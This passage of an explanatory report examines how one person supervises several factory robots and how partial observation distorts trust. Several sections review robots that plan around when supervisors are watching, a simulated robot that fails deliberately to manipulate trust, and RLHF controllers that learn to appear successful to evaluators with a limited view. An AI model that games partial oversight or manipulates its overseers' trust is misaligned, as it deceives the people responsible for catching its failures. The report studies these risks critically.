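The number of robots made a large difference. Most people with four robots caught more than 70% of the faults, while people with nine caught fewer and took longer to respond. The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, was 20.23 for the share of faults reported and 852 for response time. A plausible explanation is that people check the videos in turn. If each check takes 4 seconds (an assumed figure), a round of four takes 16 seconds, which is less than the shortest fault. A round of nine takes 36 seconds, so some faults will start and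 end between checks.

Interruptions had no significant effect on either measure (F = 0.21 and 0.05). If a robot failed while the participant was away on another task, though, Dahiya and colleagues started timing only when she returned. This was a sensible way to test whether people are slower after an interruption, but it leaves out the delay that matters most in a factory, where a jam that starts while the operator is typing a message holds up production until she looks back. The lack of a significant effect therefore can't support giving a robot supervisor extra duties.

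Participants reported a higher workload with the robot questions than without interruptions (p = 0.007), and the highest workload with the messages. With nine robots, however, the increase from the robot questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Copying messages was unrelated to the robots, and so is a bench operator's assembly work. But assembly takes up most of the operator's shift, and the robots interrupt it.

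### Evidence from factories

Most research on one person managing several robots comes from outside factories. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviews 35 studies in which one person managed several mobile robots through a screen. About 63% used only ground vehicles and 17% only drones, and the most common application was search and rescue. The review excluded industrial manipulators, the arms that do most factory robot work.

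The review found few attempts to find the point where extra robots stop helping. Two studies found a limit of nine robots, and another found a plateau at about six. These numbers depend on the task, as the maze results did, so a factory should not adopt either as a staffing rule. In *Mastering a robot workforce* (2025), the same researchers analysed 44 studies and turned the findings into a checklist for designing and evaluating multi-robot systems, which is probably more useful to a factory than a single maximum.

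Factory robots also often depend on each other. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who helped develop the fan-out model, assumed that the robots were remote from the operator and did independent tasks. In the example workplace, if the mobile robot fails to bring screws, the screwdriving arm soon stops as well. Average times measured on each robot separately would not predict that the operator would have two stopped robots with the same cause.

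*Coordinated Multi-Robot Shared Autonomy Based on Scheduling and Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2023) does deal with a manufacturing task, in which one operator corrected two robots that were sanding in parallel. An operator can correct only one robot at a time and, according to Idiap's *Making skilled manufacturing workers more effective through the supervision of multiple robots*, may be idle for long periods if the robots aren't coordinated.

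The method starts with an operator's demonstrations of the task. Variation between demonstrations shows what kinds of corrections the robots may need, and differences in speed show where a robot can go faster or slower. The software then estimates when each robot is likely to need help and adjusts the timing so that only one needs it at a time. In a preliminary study, this shortened the scheduled sanding time.

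Hagenow and colleagues reduce the time robots spend queuing, which is part of the fan-out formula. This works when the need for help is predictable, such as at a difficult edge the robot reaches every cycle, but the schedule would not include a broken sanding disc. Better scheduling also does little about unnoticed faults, which caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment.

### Faults that looking does not reveal

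Neglect time is easy to measure when a robot stops or visibly struggles, but much harder when it keeps moving normally while doing bad work. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. Its current speed makes it look effective, although it will have to turn back.

Suppose the screwdriving arm starts to leave screws loose 180 seconds after each adjustment but keeps running until 30 minutes after it. Because nobody can see when the arm starts to fail, an engineer might time it from adjustment to stop and record a neglect time of 1,800 seconds. With IT and WT at 30 seconds each, the formula then gives 31 robots per operator, when the true neglect time of 180 seconds gives four.

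Correcting the neglect time isn't enough, because the operator must still discover the fault. If each look has a one-in-ten chance of revealing it and she looks once a minute, she will miss it nine times on average before she sees it. Her average delay rises from 30 to 570 seconds, and fan-out falls to 180/(30 + 570) + 1 = 1.3. If the fault is a loose screw that looks exactly like a tight one, the chance is zero and she will never find it by looking. The formula still gives a fan-out of 1, because of the "+ 1", although she cannot properly oversee even one robot. In Olsen and Wood's maze, where trouble was visible, the measured fan-out for the fastest simple robots was 0.89, so people could not keep even one going all the time.

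She can test screws by hand instead, but this is also sampling. Suppose she tests one part every ten minutes, or six of the 120 parts the arm finishes in an hour. The arm normally gets 5% of parts wrong, but a worn component in the driver has raised that to 20%. She now has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of finding no bad parts in a full hour. Finding one bad part wouldn't prove that anything had changed either, because she has a 26% chance of finding at least one among six even when the arm is working normally. If the arm recorded the torque on every screw, she would have results for all 120 parts.

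## Understanding the situation and stopping the robot in time

A torque reading for every screw lets the operator notice a fault soon after it starts. She still has to work out what the reading means, decide what to do and act before the damage spreads. Whether she manages this depends on how much she already knows about the robot and how much time she has.

### Three levels of situation awareness

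In 1988 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (foreseeing what comes next). Missing information can cause a failure at any level.

For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 16 people who regularly worked with robots, in jobs ranging from mine inspection to practice surgery. Two used robots in manufacturing, including an artist who made large 3D works with a milling robot. The artist went to change the tool without noticing that its tip was advancing to cut, a failure of perception that caused potentially dangerous sparks.

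The other participant shared drilling and sanding work on aircraft parts with a robot. When the robot stood still to plan its next movement, the participant thought it had broken down and intervened in ways its program did not allow for, which disrupted production. The participant saw correctly that the robot was still but misunderstood why. A robot that is planning looks the same as a broken one, just as the waiting arm looked the same as the arm that was off.

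A message on a screen would have helped, and experience might too. For example, someone who knows that the robot usually plans for ten seconds has little reason to step in after five.

A participant at a craft table had a robot hand over materials at a certain spot but failed at projection: she or he did not foresee the arm's path, and the arm hit an object on the table. People cannsee the arm's planned path until it moves, so they have to guess it from earlier movements. The bench operator has the same difficulty with her mobile robot. She may hear it behind her and know what it is carrying, but not know whether it will stop at her bench or pass behind her chair.

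Situation awareness can become a circular explanation. If an operator's mistake is the only evidence that she had lost awareness, the lost awareness can't explain the mistake. Researchers try to avoid this by measuring awareness separately. In one common method, they freeze a simulation at random moments and ask the person what is happening, but they can't do that on a working production line.

### How much an operator needs to know

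An operator assembling products by hand could not keep track of everything about three robots, and most of the information would be useless to her. Senaratne and colleagues argue that researchers have too often treated complete knowledge as the ideal. They describe five kinds of mismatch between the awareness a person has and the awareness the job requires at that moment.

| Mismatch | Meaning | Typical result |
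|---|---|---|
| Latency | The person recognises late that the robot needs help | Delayed action |
| Loss | The person never recognises it | Missed action |
| Inaccuracy | The person misreads the situation | Faulty or unnecessary action |
| Incompleteness | The person knows only part of what she needs | Confusion |
| Excess | The person keeps track of more than she needs | Extra mental load and fatigue |

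Latency includes the time the operator needs to understand the problem, so it can be much longer than the delay before their next look. One participant was late to change the sandpaper on a waiting robot because another task had kept them from noticing a pop-up alert.

Of the 16 participants, 11 described delayed actions, 11 faulty ones, nine missed ones and five unnecessary ones. These mismatches evidently occur in many kinds of robot work, but the counts don't measure how often. The interviewer explained Endsley's model to the participants before asking about failures that fit it. Fourteen of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, so we can learn little from this sample about ordinary machine operators.

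All 16 agreed that the awareness they needed changed during a job. They needed more when the task was difficult or dangerous and less when a robot reliably achieved its goals. Eight mentioned that extra robots also increased the awareness they needed. By this reasoning, the operator in the example workplace needs to know very little about the palletising arm while it stacks normally. If it stops halfway through a stack, she suddenly needs to know a lot and may not have time to learn it.

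### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator is "out of the loop" when automation does the work and she only monitors it, which can leave her slow or clumsy when she has to take over. Bainbridge's classic explanation, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. She gets the rare, difficult cases but loses the routine work that would have prepared her for them.

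Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

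Operators also need time to build up knowledge of what the plant is doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once doesn't have time to prepare this way.

Monitoring doesn't make up for the lost practice. Bainbridge cites research that people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do this job better, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

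Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a bearing in the screwdriving arm wears and the controller raises the motor current to keep the torque constant. The torque readings look normal until the motor reaches its limit, and then the arm suddenly starts leaving screws loose. A record of the current would have revealed the wear earlier. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes of this kind.

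Better automation makes the lack of practice worse. If the screwdriving arm got 99.9% of its parts right instead of 95%, it would make about one bad part per shift instead of 48, and the operator would get far less practice recognising bad parts. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, calls this the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to have critical information and to be able to take over.

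As one remedy, Bainbridge suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. The operator could fasten some screws herself each day, which would also remind her how a correctly tightened screw feels.

The argument only partly applies to factory robots. Bainbridge was most concerned with processes that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A robot arm can usually just stop, and pressing a stop button takes little skill. The operator needs her skills afterwards, when she has to find the cause, free a jammed arm and restart it. Many of the deaths in Layne's records happened during this kind of work.

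#### Experiments on taking over

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the problem in 1995 with a navigation task. They varied how much control people kept by having an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, automate the task partly or fully, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people shifted from actively working on the problem to passively following the system.

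Johnson (2025), who writes about human-centred industrial systems, draws on Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
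|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery from failures. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went from presenting information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six measured that performance, so the figure is much less secure than it looks.

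The finding on situation awareness is also weak. Onnasch and colleagues counted some operator errors as evidence of lost awareness, which raises the problem of circularity again. The results also conflicted. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), compared levels of automation in a dynamic control task and found that perceived workload rose too.

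Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data of this kind can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They consider such systems different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, which gives the objection some force. A factory can reasonably expect highly automated work to make takeovers harder, but it can't use these correlations to estimate how many seconds its own operators will lose.

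Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a poor takeover would have serious consequences. In the palletising cell, for instance, the software could show the likely causes of a jam and let the operator choose the remedy. She would get regular practice, although each jam would take longer to clear than if the arm cleared it automatically.

### The intervention chain

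Even a well-practised operator needs time to intervene. After the first sign appears, she has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the robot needs time to stop. The whole chain has to fit into the intervention window, *W*, which runs from the first available sign of a problem to the moment when acting no longer helps:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) ≤ W

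Suppose a stack on the pallet starts to lean and falls 60 seconds after the tilt becomes visible on the operator's screen. She looks at the screen once a minute, so she notices the tilt after 30 seconds on average. She then needs 10 seconds to understand it, 5 to decide and 5 to reach the stop button, and the arm takes 1 second to stop. On average, the arm stops 51 seconds after the tilt becomes visible, which seems fast enough.

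But the average is misleading. The steps after noticing take 21 seconds, so she has to see the tilt within the first 39 seconds. She has a 39/60, or 65%, chance of doing so, and in the other 35% of cases the stack falls. If she first blames the camera angle and loses another 15 seconds, her chance of success drops to 24/60, or 40%. A factory that relies on her needs to know how often she will be too late, as well as how long she takes on average.

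The operator's time to understand the situation and stop the robot starts at the first sign they could observe, which may come long after the fault begins. Wanda Holbrook could see that the fixture held a hitch, but not that the sensor wrongly read it as empty. The first sign of danger she could see may have been the robot moving towards her, when she had very little time to get away. An earlier warning gives the operator more time without requiring a faster reaction.

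### Fast hazards and the protective separation distance

When someone walks towards a moving robot, there may be less than a second to stop it. Speed and separation monitoring is one safety function for this situation. Sensors measure the distance between the person and the robot, and the control system stops the robot if that distance falls below a minimum, called the protective separation distance.

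The method has its own clause in *Robots and robotic devices*, a technical specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions and The Robot Report, ISO merged the specification's content into ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and cells, when it revised that standard in 2025. ISO (2025) still presents the standard as a complement to the older specification.

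In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + D + M

Here *v_h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *v_r* is the robot's speed towards the person. *T_r* is the time the protective system takes to react, *T_s* is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *D* is the distance it travels while stopping. *M* is a safety margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand or arm could reach in before the sensor detects it. The person keeps walking throughout both periods. The robot continues at full speed while the system reacts and then brakes.

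Assume that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot stops in 0.3 seconds over a distance of 0.15 metres, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. With a sensor system that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the distance is

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 ≈ 1.1 metres

Now suppose, purely for comparison, that a person has to see the danger and press a stop button, which takes 1.5 seconds:

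S = 1.6 × (1.5 + 0.3) + 1 × 1.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 ≈ 4.7 metres

Every additional second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres. The 1.5-second reaction time applies to someone who is watching the robot with a stop button within reach. If the operator looks up only once every 10 seconds, she could take 11.5 seconds to react and would need almost 31 metres. The formula does not account for her stepping aside, but a factory cannot count on her doing so when she is concentrating on her own work.

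Even 1.1 metres is too much for the screwdriving arm, which works right beside the operator. With these settings, the arm would stand still whenever she was at her bench. Slowing the arm would shorten the distance only somewhat, because her own movement accounts for 0.64 metres of it. For work this close, ISO/TS 15066 offers another method, power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot can press on or hit a person. Speed and separation monitoring is better suited to a larger arm that people approach only occasionally.

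### Slow faults and the wrong screw setting

A quality fault can leave the operator far more time to respond. Suppose someone enters the wrong torque setting for a new product, and the screwdriving arm leaves every screw too loose. The arm finishes two parts a minute, so if the operator discovers the mistake after 20 minutes, it has affected 40 parts. Taking 1.5 seconds rather than 0.1 to press the stop button makes no practical difference, and she has time to test another screw, look up the work order or ask a colleague.

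How many parts the operator can still repair depends on where they go next. If they stay in the building for two hours, she can retrieve all 40 parts and tighten the screws. But if the next station glues a cover over the screws five minutes after each part arrives, about 30 are sealed by the time she finds the mistake. Stopping the arm protects future parts, but each finished part has its own, shorter window for repair.

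Testing one part with a screwdriver every ten minutes would catch this fault much sooner. Since every screw is loose, the first test would reveal it, after at most 20 bad parts and about 10 on average.

An automatic check might miss the mistake. If the arm compares each torque reading with a wrong setting, every screw passes. The operator can catch the error by comparing the setting with the work order. Bainbridge argued that no one can check a fast computer's decisions one by one in real time, but an operator can judge at a higher level whether they are acceptable. Here, the operator can see that the torque is wrong for the product without following every turn of the screwdriver.

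### Dividing the work between safety functions and people

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Manual shutdown can work when the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, a well-practised emergency response may gain some time.

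The leaning stack falls into this middle range. A sensor could detect the tilt and pause the arm, and the operator could then decide whether to straighten the cartons or continue. If the stack stays upright, she no longer has to diagnose the problem within 60 seconds, although production is paused until she decides.

A paused robot can still be dangerous because it can start moving again while someone is reaching into its workspace. Some of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed felt no need to attend immediately to a robot that was idle or waiting for input. This makes sense if the delay only reduces production, but the protection against unexpected movement has to remain in place while the operator investigates.

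Automation can handle even a slow fault better than a person if engineers can define the fault exactly, for example as a torque reading below a correctly set limit, because people are poor at watching for rare events. Human oversight can add most when a fault develops slowly and recognising it takes knowledge that the automatic check lacks, such as which product the customer ordered. The operator can use that knowledge only if she has access to the arm's settings and enough time away from her own assembly work to check them.

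## How partial observation distorts trust

How often an operator checks a robot depends partly on how well she thinks it works, and she judges that from the results she has seen. If she sees most of its successes and few of its failures, she will think it is better than it is, even if she counts carefully and remembers everything. If she hears about nearly every fault but rarely notices good work, she will think it is worse than it is.

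### A model based on visible results

Suppose an operator's trust is simply her estimate of the robot's reliability, *r*, the share of jobs it does properly. She updates the estimate only when she sees a result. She sees a success with probability v_s and a failure with probability v_f, so the robot appears to her to have a reliability of

r·v_s / (r·v_s + (1 − r)·v_f)

In one hour, the screwdriving arm in the example workplace finishes 114 good parts and 6 bad ones. The table shows the average result for three ways of observing these parts.

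| What the operator sees | Good parts seen | Bad parts seen | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 114 | 6 | 5% |
| 80% of good parts, 20% of bad parts | 91.2 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| 10% of good parts, 90% of bad parts | 11.4 | 5.4 | 32% |

The arm performs identically in all three rows. The second row could describe an operator who glances at 80% of the parts as they leave the arm but recognises only a quarter of the faults, because she can spot a missing screw but not a loose one. She is likely to overtrust the arm. If she also counts the bad parts she mistook for good ones, the apparent failure rate falls slightly further, to 1.25%. In the third row, she concentrates on her assembly work and rarely looks at the arm, but workers at the next station bring back nine out of ten bad parts, so she is likely to undertrust it.

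The size of the error depends on the ratio of v_s to v_f. The true odds of a good part are 114 to 6, or 19 to 1. If she is four times as likely to see a success as a failure, the odds appear four times as high, at 76 to 1. If v_s and v_f are equal, her estimate is right on average even if both are only 5%, although such a small sample can still mislead her.

Watching for longer in the same way doesn't correct the error. Over an eight-hour shift, the operator in the second row sees about 739 results and still gets a failure rate of 1.3%, but she has more reason to feel sure of it. She could correct the figure if she knew v_s and v_f, but finding v_f requires knowing how many failures she missed. Testing randomly chosen parts avoids this problem because a bad part is as likely to be picked as a good one.

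*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) presents a more detailed model based on the same principle. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, and updates it from the robot's performance history. The average of the curve is α/(α + β), where α stands for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. If both start at 1, and each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, trust begins at 0.5. Early results change trust more than later ones. A first success raises it to 0.67, while an eleventh success in a row raises it only from 0.917 to 0.923.

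This method avoids having to keep asking the operator how much she trusts the robot, but the robot's performance history can differ from what she has seen. From the arm's full record, the simple version above predicts trust of 0.94 after an hour. It would predict 0.98 for an operator who had seen 91 good parts and one bad one, and 0.67 for one who had seen 11 good and five bad. Software that used the full record would predict 0.94 for both operators and would not detect either error.

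### How trust changes what the operator sees

So far v_s and v_f have been fixed, but in practice they depend on how much the operator trusts the robot. Suppose the operator in the second row becomes confident enough to stop picking up parts and only glances at them as they pass. She sees as many successes as before, but v_f drops from 0.20 to 0.05. The apparent failure rate falls from 1.3% to 0.3% even though the arm has not improved, which gives her even less reason to pick up a part.

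She will also be slower to discover a change. Suppose wear raises the arm's failure rate to 20%, or 24 bad parts an hour. She will need five random tests, on average, to find a bad part. If she tests a part every ten minutes, that takes about 50 minutes, during which the arm makes 20 bad parts. If she trusts the arm enough to test only once an hour, it takes about five hours, and the arm makes 120 bad parts.

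*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models this kind of feedback between a supervisor and a robot. The more the supervisor trusts the robot, the less likely she is to watch it. In one demonstration with four trust levels, the chance that she watched was 100%, 74%, 49% and 24%, from lowest trust to highest. The robot can take the route she expects or a more efficient one that looks wrong to her. She loses trust if she watches it take the odd-looking route, but gains trust if she doesn't watch and later learns that it reached its goal. At the third level, the same behaviour therefore raises her trust 51% of the time and lowers it 49% of the time, depending only on whether she was watching.

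The model rests on the plausible assumption that supervisors watch less as their trust grows. To test how well a robot could plan around this tendency, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, for a ten-round game. In each round, a participant either watched a robot cross a map and could stop it, or labelled images for an extra 100 points. A successful robot earned them 100 points, a robot they stopped earned 50, and a robot that failed cost them 200. If participants kept their labelling points after a failure, they could expect to earn more points on average by looking away whenever they thought the chance of failure was below 40%. An operator with her own assembly work similarly has to choose between doing it and watching the robot.

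The participants' map differed from the robot's, so its efficient route looked like a mistake. In the last round, trust averaged 0.39 out of 1 among participants whose robot always took this route. Trust averaged 0.74 when the robot took the expected route while trust was low and the efficient one once it was high, and 0.55 when the robot chose between the routes at random.

The first group's low score reflects undertrust caused by partial observation. People saw the robot's movements but not the map that explained them, and anyone who stopped the robot never saw it arrive. In terms of the visibility model, they counted successes as failures.

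Zahedi and colleagues let participants choose when to watch the robot, so the study did not control who saw what. The researchers excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they thought these people had seen too little of the robot's behaviour to notice the differences. Excluding them makes sense for comparing robots, but it removes the people who relied most on a robot they couldn't see.

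Another problem with applying the strategy in a factory is that the model assumes the robot understands the task correctly, so complete trust does no harm. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong and suggest adding a penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching. The screwdriving arm gets one part in twenty wrong. If it behaved as expected until the operator stopped checking, she would trust it more than its error rate justifies.

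### Low trust and missed evidence

Undertrust can correct itself if it makes the operator look more often. The operator in the third row of the table might start inspecting every part, find that most are good and raise her estimate. This takes time from her own work but gives her a fair sample.

An operator who takes over a robot's task doesn't learn how the robot would have done. If she fastens every difficult screw by hand, for example, she never finds out whether the arm could do it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) measured how trust changed when people stepped in and when they didn't, using videos of a robot clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, participants could leave it alone or pick up the object themselves. Across 222 people's answers,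 trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When the person stepped in, trust stayed about the same or dropped slightly.

People who trusted the robot more stepped in less, particularly for the glass. A model that included trust predicted their decisions slightly better than one without it, but it also had more parameters, which would help it fit the data even if trust had no effect.

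Chen and colleagues then programmed a robot to estimate the person's trust and plan around it. It moved the bottles first and the glass last, after it had demonstrated its ability. A second robot did not account for trust and began with the glass, which was worth the most points. In an online experiment, 201 people watched recorded videos and intervened 31% less often at the glass and 54% less often at the can with the trust-aware robot than with the second robot. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, the trust-aware robot had 71% fewer interventions at the glass and none at the can. It also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

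The robots in these two experiments never failed, and Chen and colleagues did not vary what participants could see. The experiments therefore show how people come to trust a reliable robot. Until it broke a glass, a robot that was bad with glasses would have gained much the same trust by starting with the bottles.

### Why more trust is not always better

Chen and colleagues examined that danger in a simulation in which the robot had a 90% chance of failing with the glass. One version of the robot tried to maximise trust. It reached for the glass first, while the simulated person still had little trust and would probably step in, so its weakness seldom showed. The other version tried to maximise the team's score. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If she did not, it inferred that her trust was too high and dropped the bottles to make her more likely to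 take the glass herself.

Over 10,000 runs, the version that maximised the score averaged −1.33 points and the version that maximised trust averaged −1.67. The difference was statistically significant but small (effect size 0.1), and no people took part. The result supports the narrow conclusion that a robot can gain trust while scoring worse, but it is not good evidence that deliberate failures would work with real operators.

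A factory has reasons to avoid robots that fail on purpose to make operators more careful. When Chen and colleagues' robot arm deliberately drops bottles to make a person careful with a glass, she cannot see that the drops are intentional, so she underestimates how well it handles bottles. The tactic may also fail, because Chen and colleagues treat trust as a single number for the whole robot, which they list as a limitation. An operator whose trust has high specificity would distinguish between bottles and glasses, so bad results with one would not necessarily make her careful with the other. A robot that asked for help with the glass could get the same caution without dropping anything. However, Chen and colleagues' arm could not speak, and they argue that people may ignore a warning after a long run of good performance, as when drivers disregard Tesla's instruction to keep their hands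 on the wheel.

### Trust passed on by colleagues

Operators also form opinions of robots they haven't watched. At a shift change, one operator may tell the next that the palletising arm has been running well, and a remote supervisor may depend on what people on the floor say about it. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the Beta model to cover this second-hand trust.

In their model, a person compares a teammate's trust in a robot with her own. If the teammate's is higher, her good experience α increases by

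weight × trust in the teammate × difference in trust

If a colleague rates a robot higher than the operator does, her good experience α increases by the difference between their ratings, multiplied by her trust in the colleague and a weight. If the colleague's rating is lower, her bad experience β increases in the same way. Say the operator's trust in the palletising arm is 0.70, with α at 7 and β at 3. A colleague whom she trusts at 0.8 rates the arm at 0.90. With a weight of 5, α grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8, and her trust becomes 7.8/10.8, or about 0.72.

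Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched pictures for threats with help from two simulated drones. One drone was accurate 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, saw how many correct choices it had made, and rated it. The partners then exchanged ratings, and each rated the drone the other had used.

The model's typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. When Guo, Yang and Shi left out second-hand experience, the errors rose to 0.085 and 0.107. So people seem to change their trust in a robot because of what a teammate reports. Some of the improvement may come from the two extra parameters per person and robot, since Guo, Yang and Shi fitted and tested the model on the same ratings.

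In every session, each person had a complete score for her own drone but only a rating for the other drone. Nobody received a selective view of successes or failures. The experiment shows that trust can pass between people, but it doesn't test what happens when the first person's trust is misplaced.

The model suggests that the error would spread between operators. It accounts for how much an operator trusts her colleague but not for how the colleague arrived at her rating of the palletising arm. A colleague who has watched the arm through the same camera has missed the same faults on the far side of the stack. If both rate the arm highly, their agreement may make them more confident without adding any evidence. The operator would learn more by asking how many stacks her colleague had inspected from behind.

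### An experiment that changed the view

Only one of these studies varied how people saw the robot's work. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take turns with a robot arm to place blocks, building structures from ten blocks. On their own turns, participants controlled the arm from a keyboard. They saw the blocks directly in one task, only through two cameras in a second, and through cameras with inverted images in a third.

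Trust was lowest with the direct view, higher with the cameras and highest with the inverted pictures. This is surprising because *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) reports that people in earlier research tended to trust physically present robots more than robots shown on a video screen.

The blocks experiment can't show whether the worse view itself raised trust, because each view came with a different structure to build, and the tasks became harder as the view became worse. Participants also reported more mental effort in the harder tasks. They may have trusted the robot more because they were struggling to place blocks themselves and it seemed good by comparison. A poor view also hides successes, so the visibility model predicts higher trust only if the view hides a larger share of failures than of successes.

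A direct test would keep the robot, the task and the failure rate the same and change only which results people see. One group might see 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and another the reverse. If the model is right, the first group should expect fewer failures and check less often. None of the studies above did this, so they support the separate steps of the argument but not the size of the errors in the table.

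### Measuring trust

Finding such errors in a factory would require measuring the operator's trust. Chen and colleagues, Zahedi and colleagues, and Guo, Fan and colleagues all used a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir. Its four questions cover how far a person can predict the robot's behaviour, how far she can count on it, how much faith she has that it will cope with similar situations, and how much she trusts it overall.

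According to Rezaei Khavas, people filling in questionnaires may give the answers they think the researchers want, and may report more trust than they would act on if something were at stake. Researchers also tend to ask only once, after the task, so they miss how trust changed during it. They can instead infer trust from behaviour, such as how often someone intervenes, but then they have to decide which behaviour counts as trust, the difficulty Lee and See raised.

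Neither method shows whether trust is calibrated, which requires comparing it with the robot's performance. A factory could ask the operator how many of the arm's last 100 parts she thinks were bad and check her answer against a torque record. If she says one and the record shows five, she is overestimating the arm, however she rates her trust on a seven-point scale.

Some researchers try to estimate trust continuously from bodily signals. Guo, Fan and colleagues recorded heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity while people stacked blocks, and asked the Muir trust questions after each block. Their software used these signals and a measure of the structure's stability to classify trust as low, medium or high, with 81.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 78.5% with the bodily signals alone and 73.1% with the stability measure alone. Trust and mental effort rose together across the three tasks,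 so the software may have partly detected effort.

In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to manufacturing. Each participant held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt that she believed was a hazardous chemical. The robot varied its speed, its distance from her and the height at which it poured. After each round, she said whether the latest movement or her previous favourite made her trust the robot more.

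Sensors on her body tracked her movements, and the software estimated the direction of her gaze from the position of her head. It also measured how far she moved, how quickly she reacted and how closely her hand speed matched the robot's. It used the differences between two rounds to predict, with 84.07% accuracy, which movement she preferred.

That accuracy warrants some caution. The 14 participants supplied 210 comparisons, and Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial ones, each labeled according to the most similar real comparisons. This probably made the data easier to classify than data from new people would be. The labels also record only which of two movements a person preferred, not whether she trusted the robot enough or too much. All participants had the same close view of the robot.

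Reaction time and attention to the task influenced the predictions most. Participants usually preferred the new movement when they paid less attention to the task, which Campagna and colleagues suggest may reflect confidence in the robot. One participant, however, preferred it when paying more attention, so the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. In the example workplace, the operator might look away from the screwdriving arm because she trusts it or because she has a product to finish, and a head-tracking camera would record the same movement either way.

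*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Krüger and Prilla's complaint that most trust models leave out physical collaboration. The pouring and block-stacking experiments partly address this, but the drone and map experiments took place entirely on screens. A participant in an on-screen task may lose points, whereas an operator who works within reach of a robot arm can get hurt if she trusts it too much.

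### Robots trained on human ratings

An operator with a distorted view of a robot may check it too seldom, but her mistake can change how the robot works only if its controller is trained on people's ratings. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. Software learns to predict these choices, and the controller then learns to produce attempts that people would choose. If people see only part of each attempt, the controller learns to do well on that part.

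*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early case from 2017 in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. Such mistakes are easy to make with a single camera. A gripper that stops between the lens and an object can look as if it is holding the object, and only a second camera at the side would show the gap. If evaluators reward what looks like a grasp, the controller can earn the reward without learning to grasp.

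Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what this kind of training leads to. They give every attempt a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs, which is the value an evaluator expects after seeing what she can see. When G_obs is higher, the difference is an overestimate, E⁺. When G is higher, it is an underestimate, E⁻. In every case,

G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻

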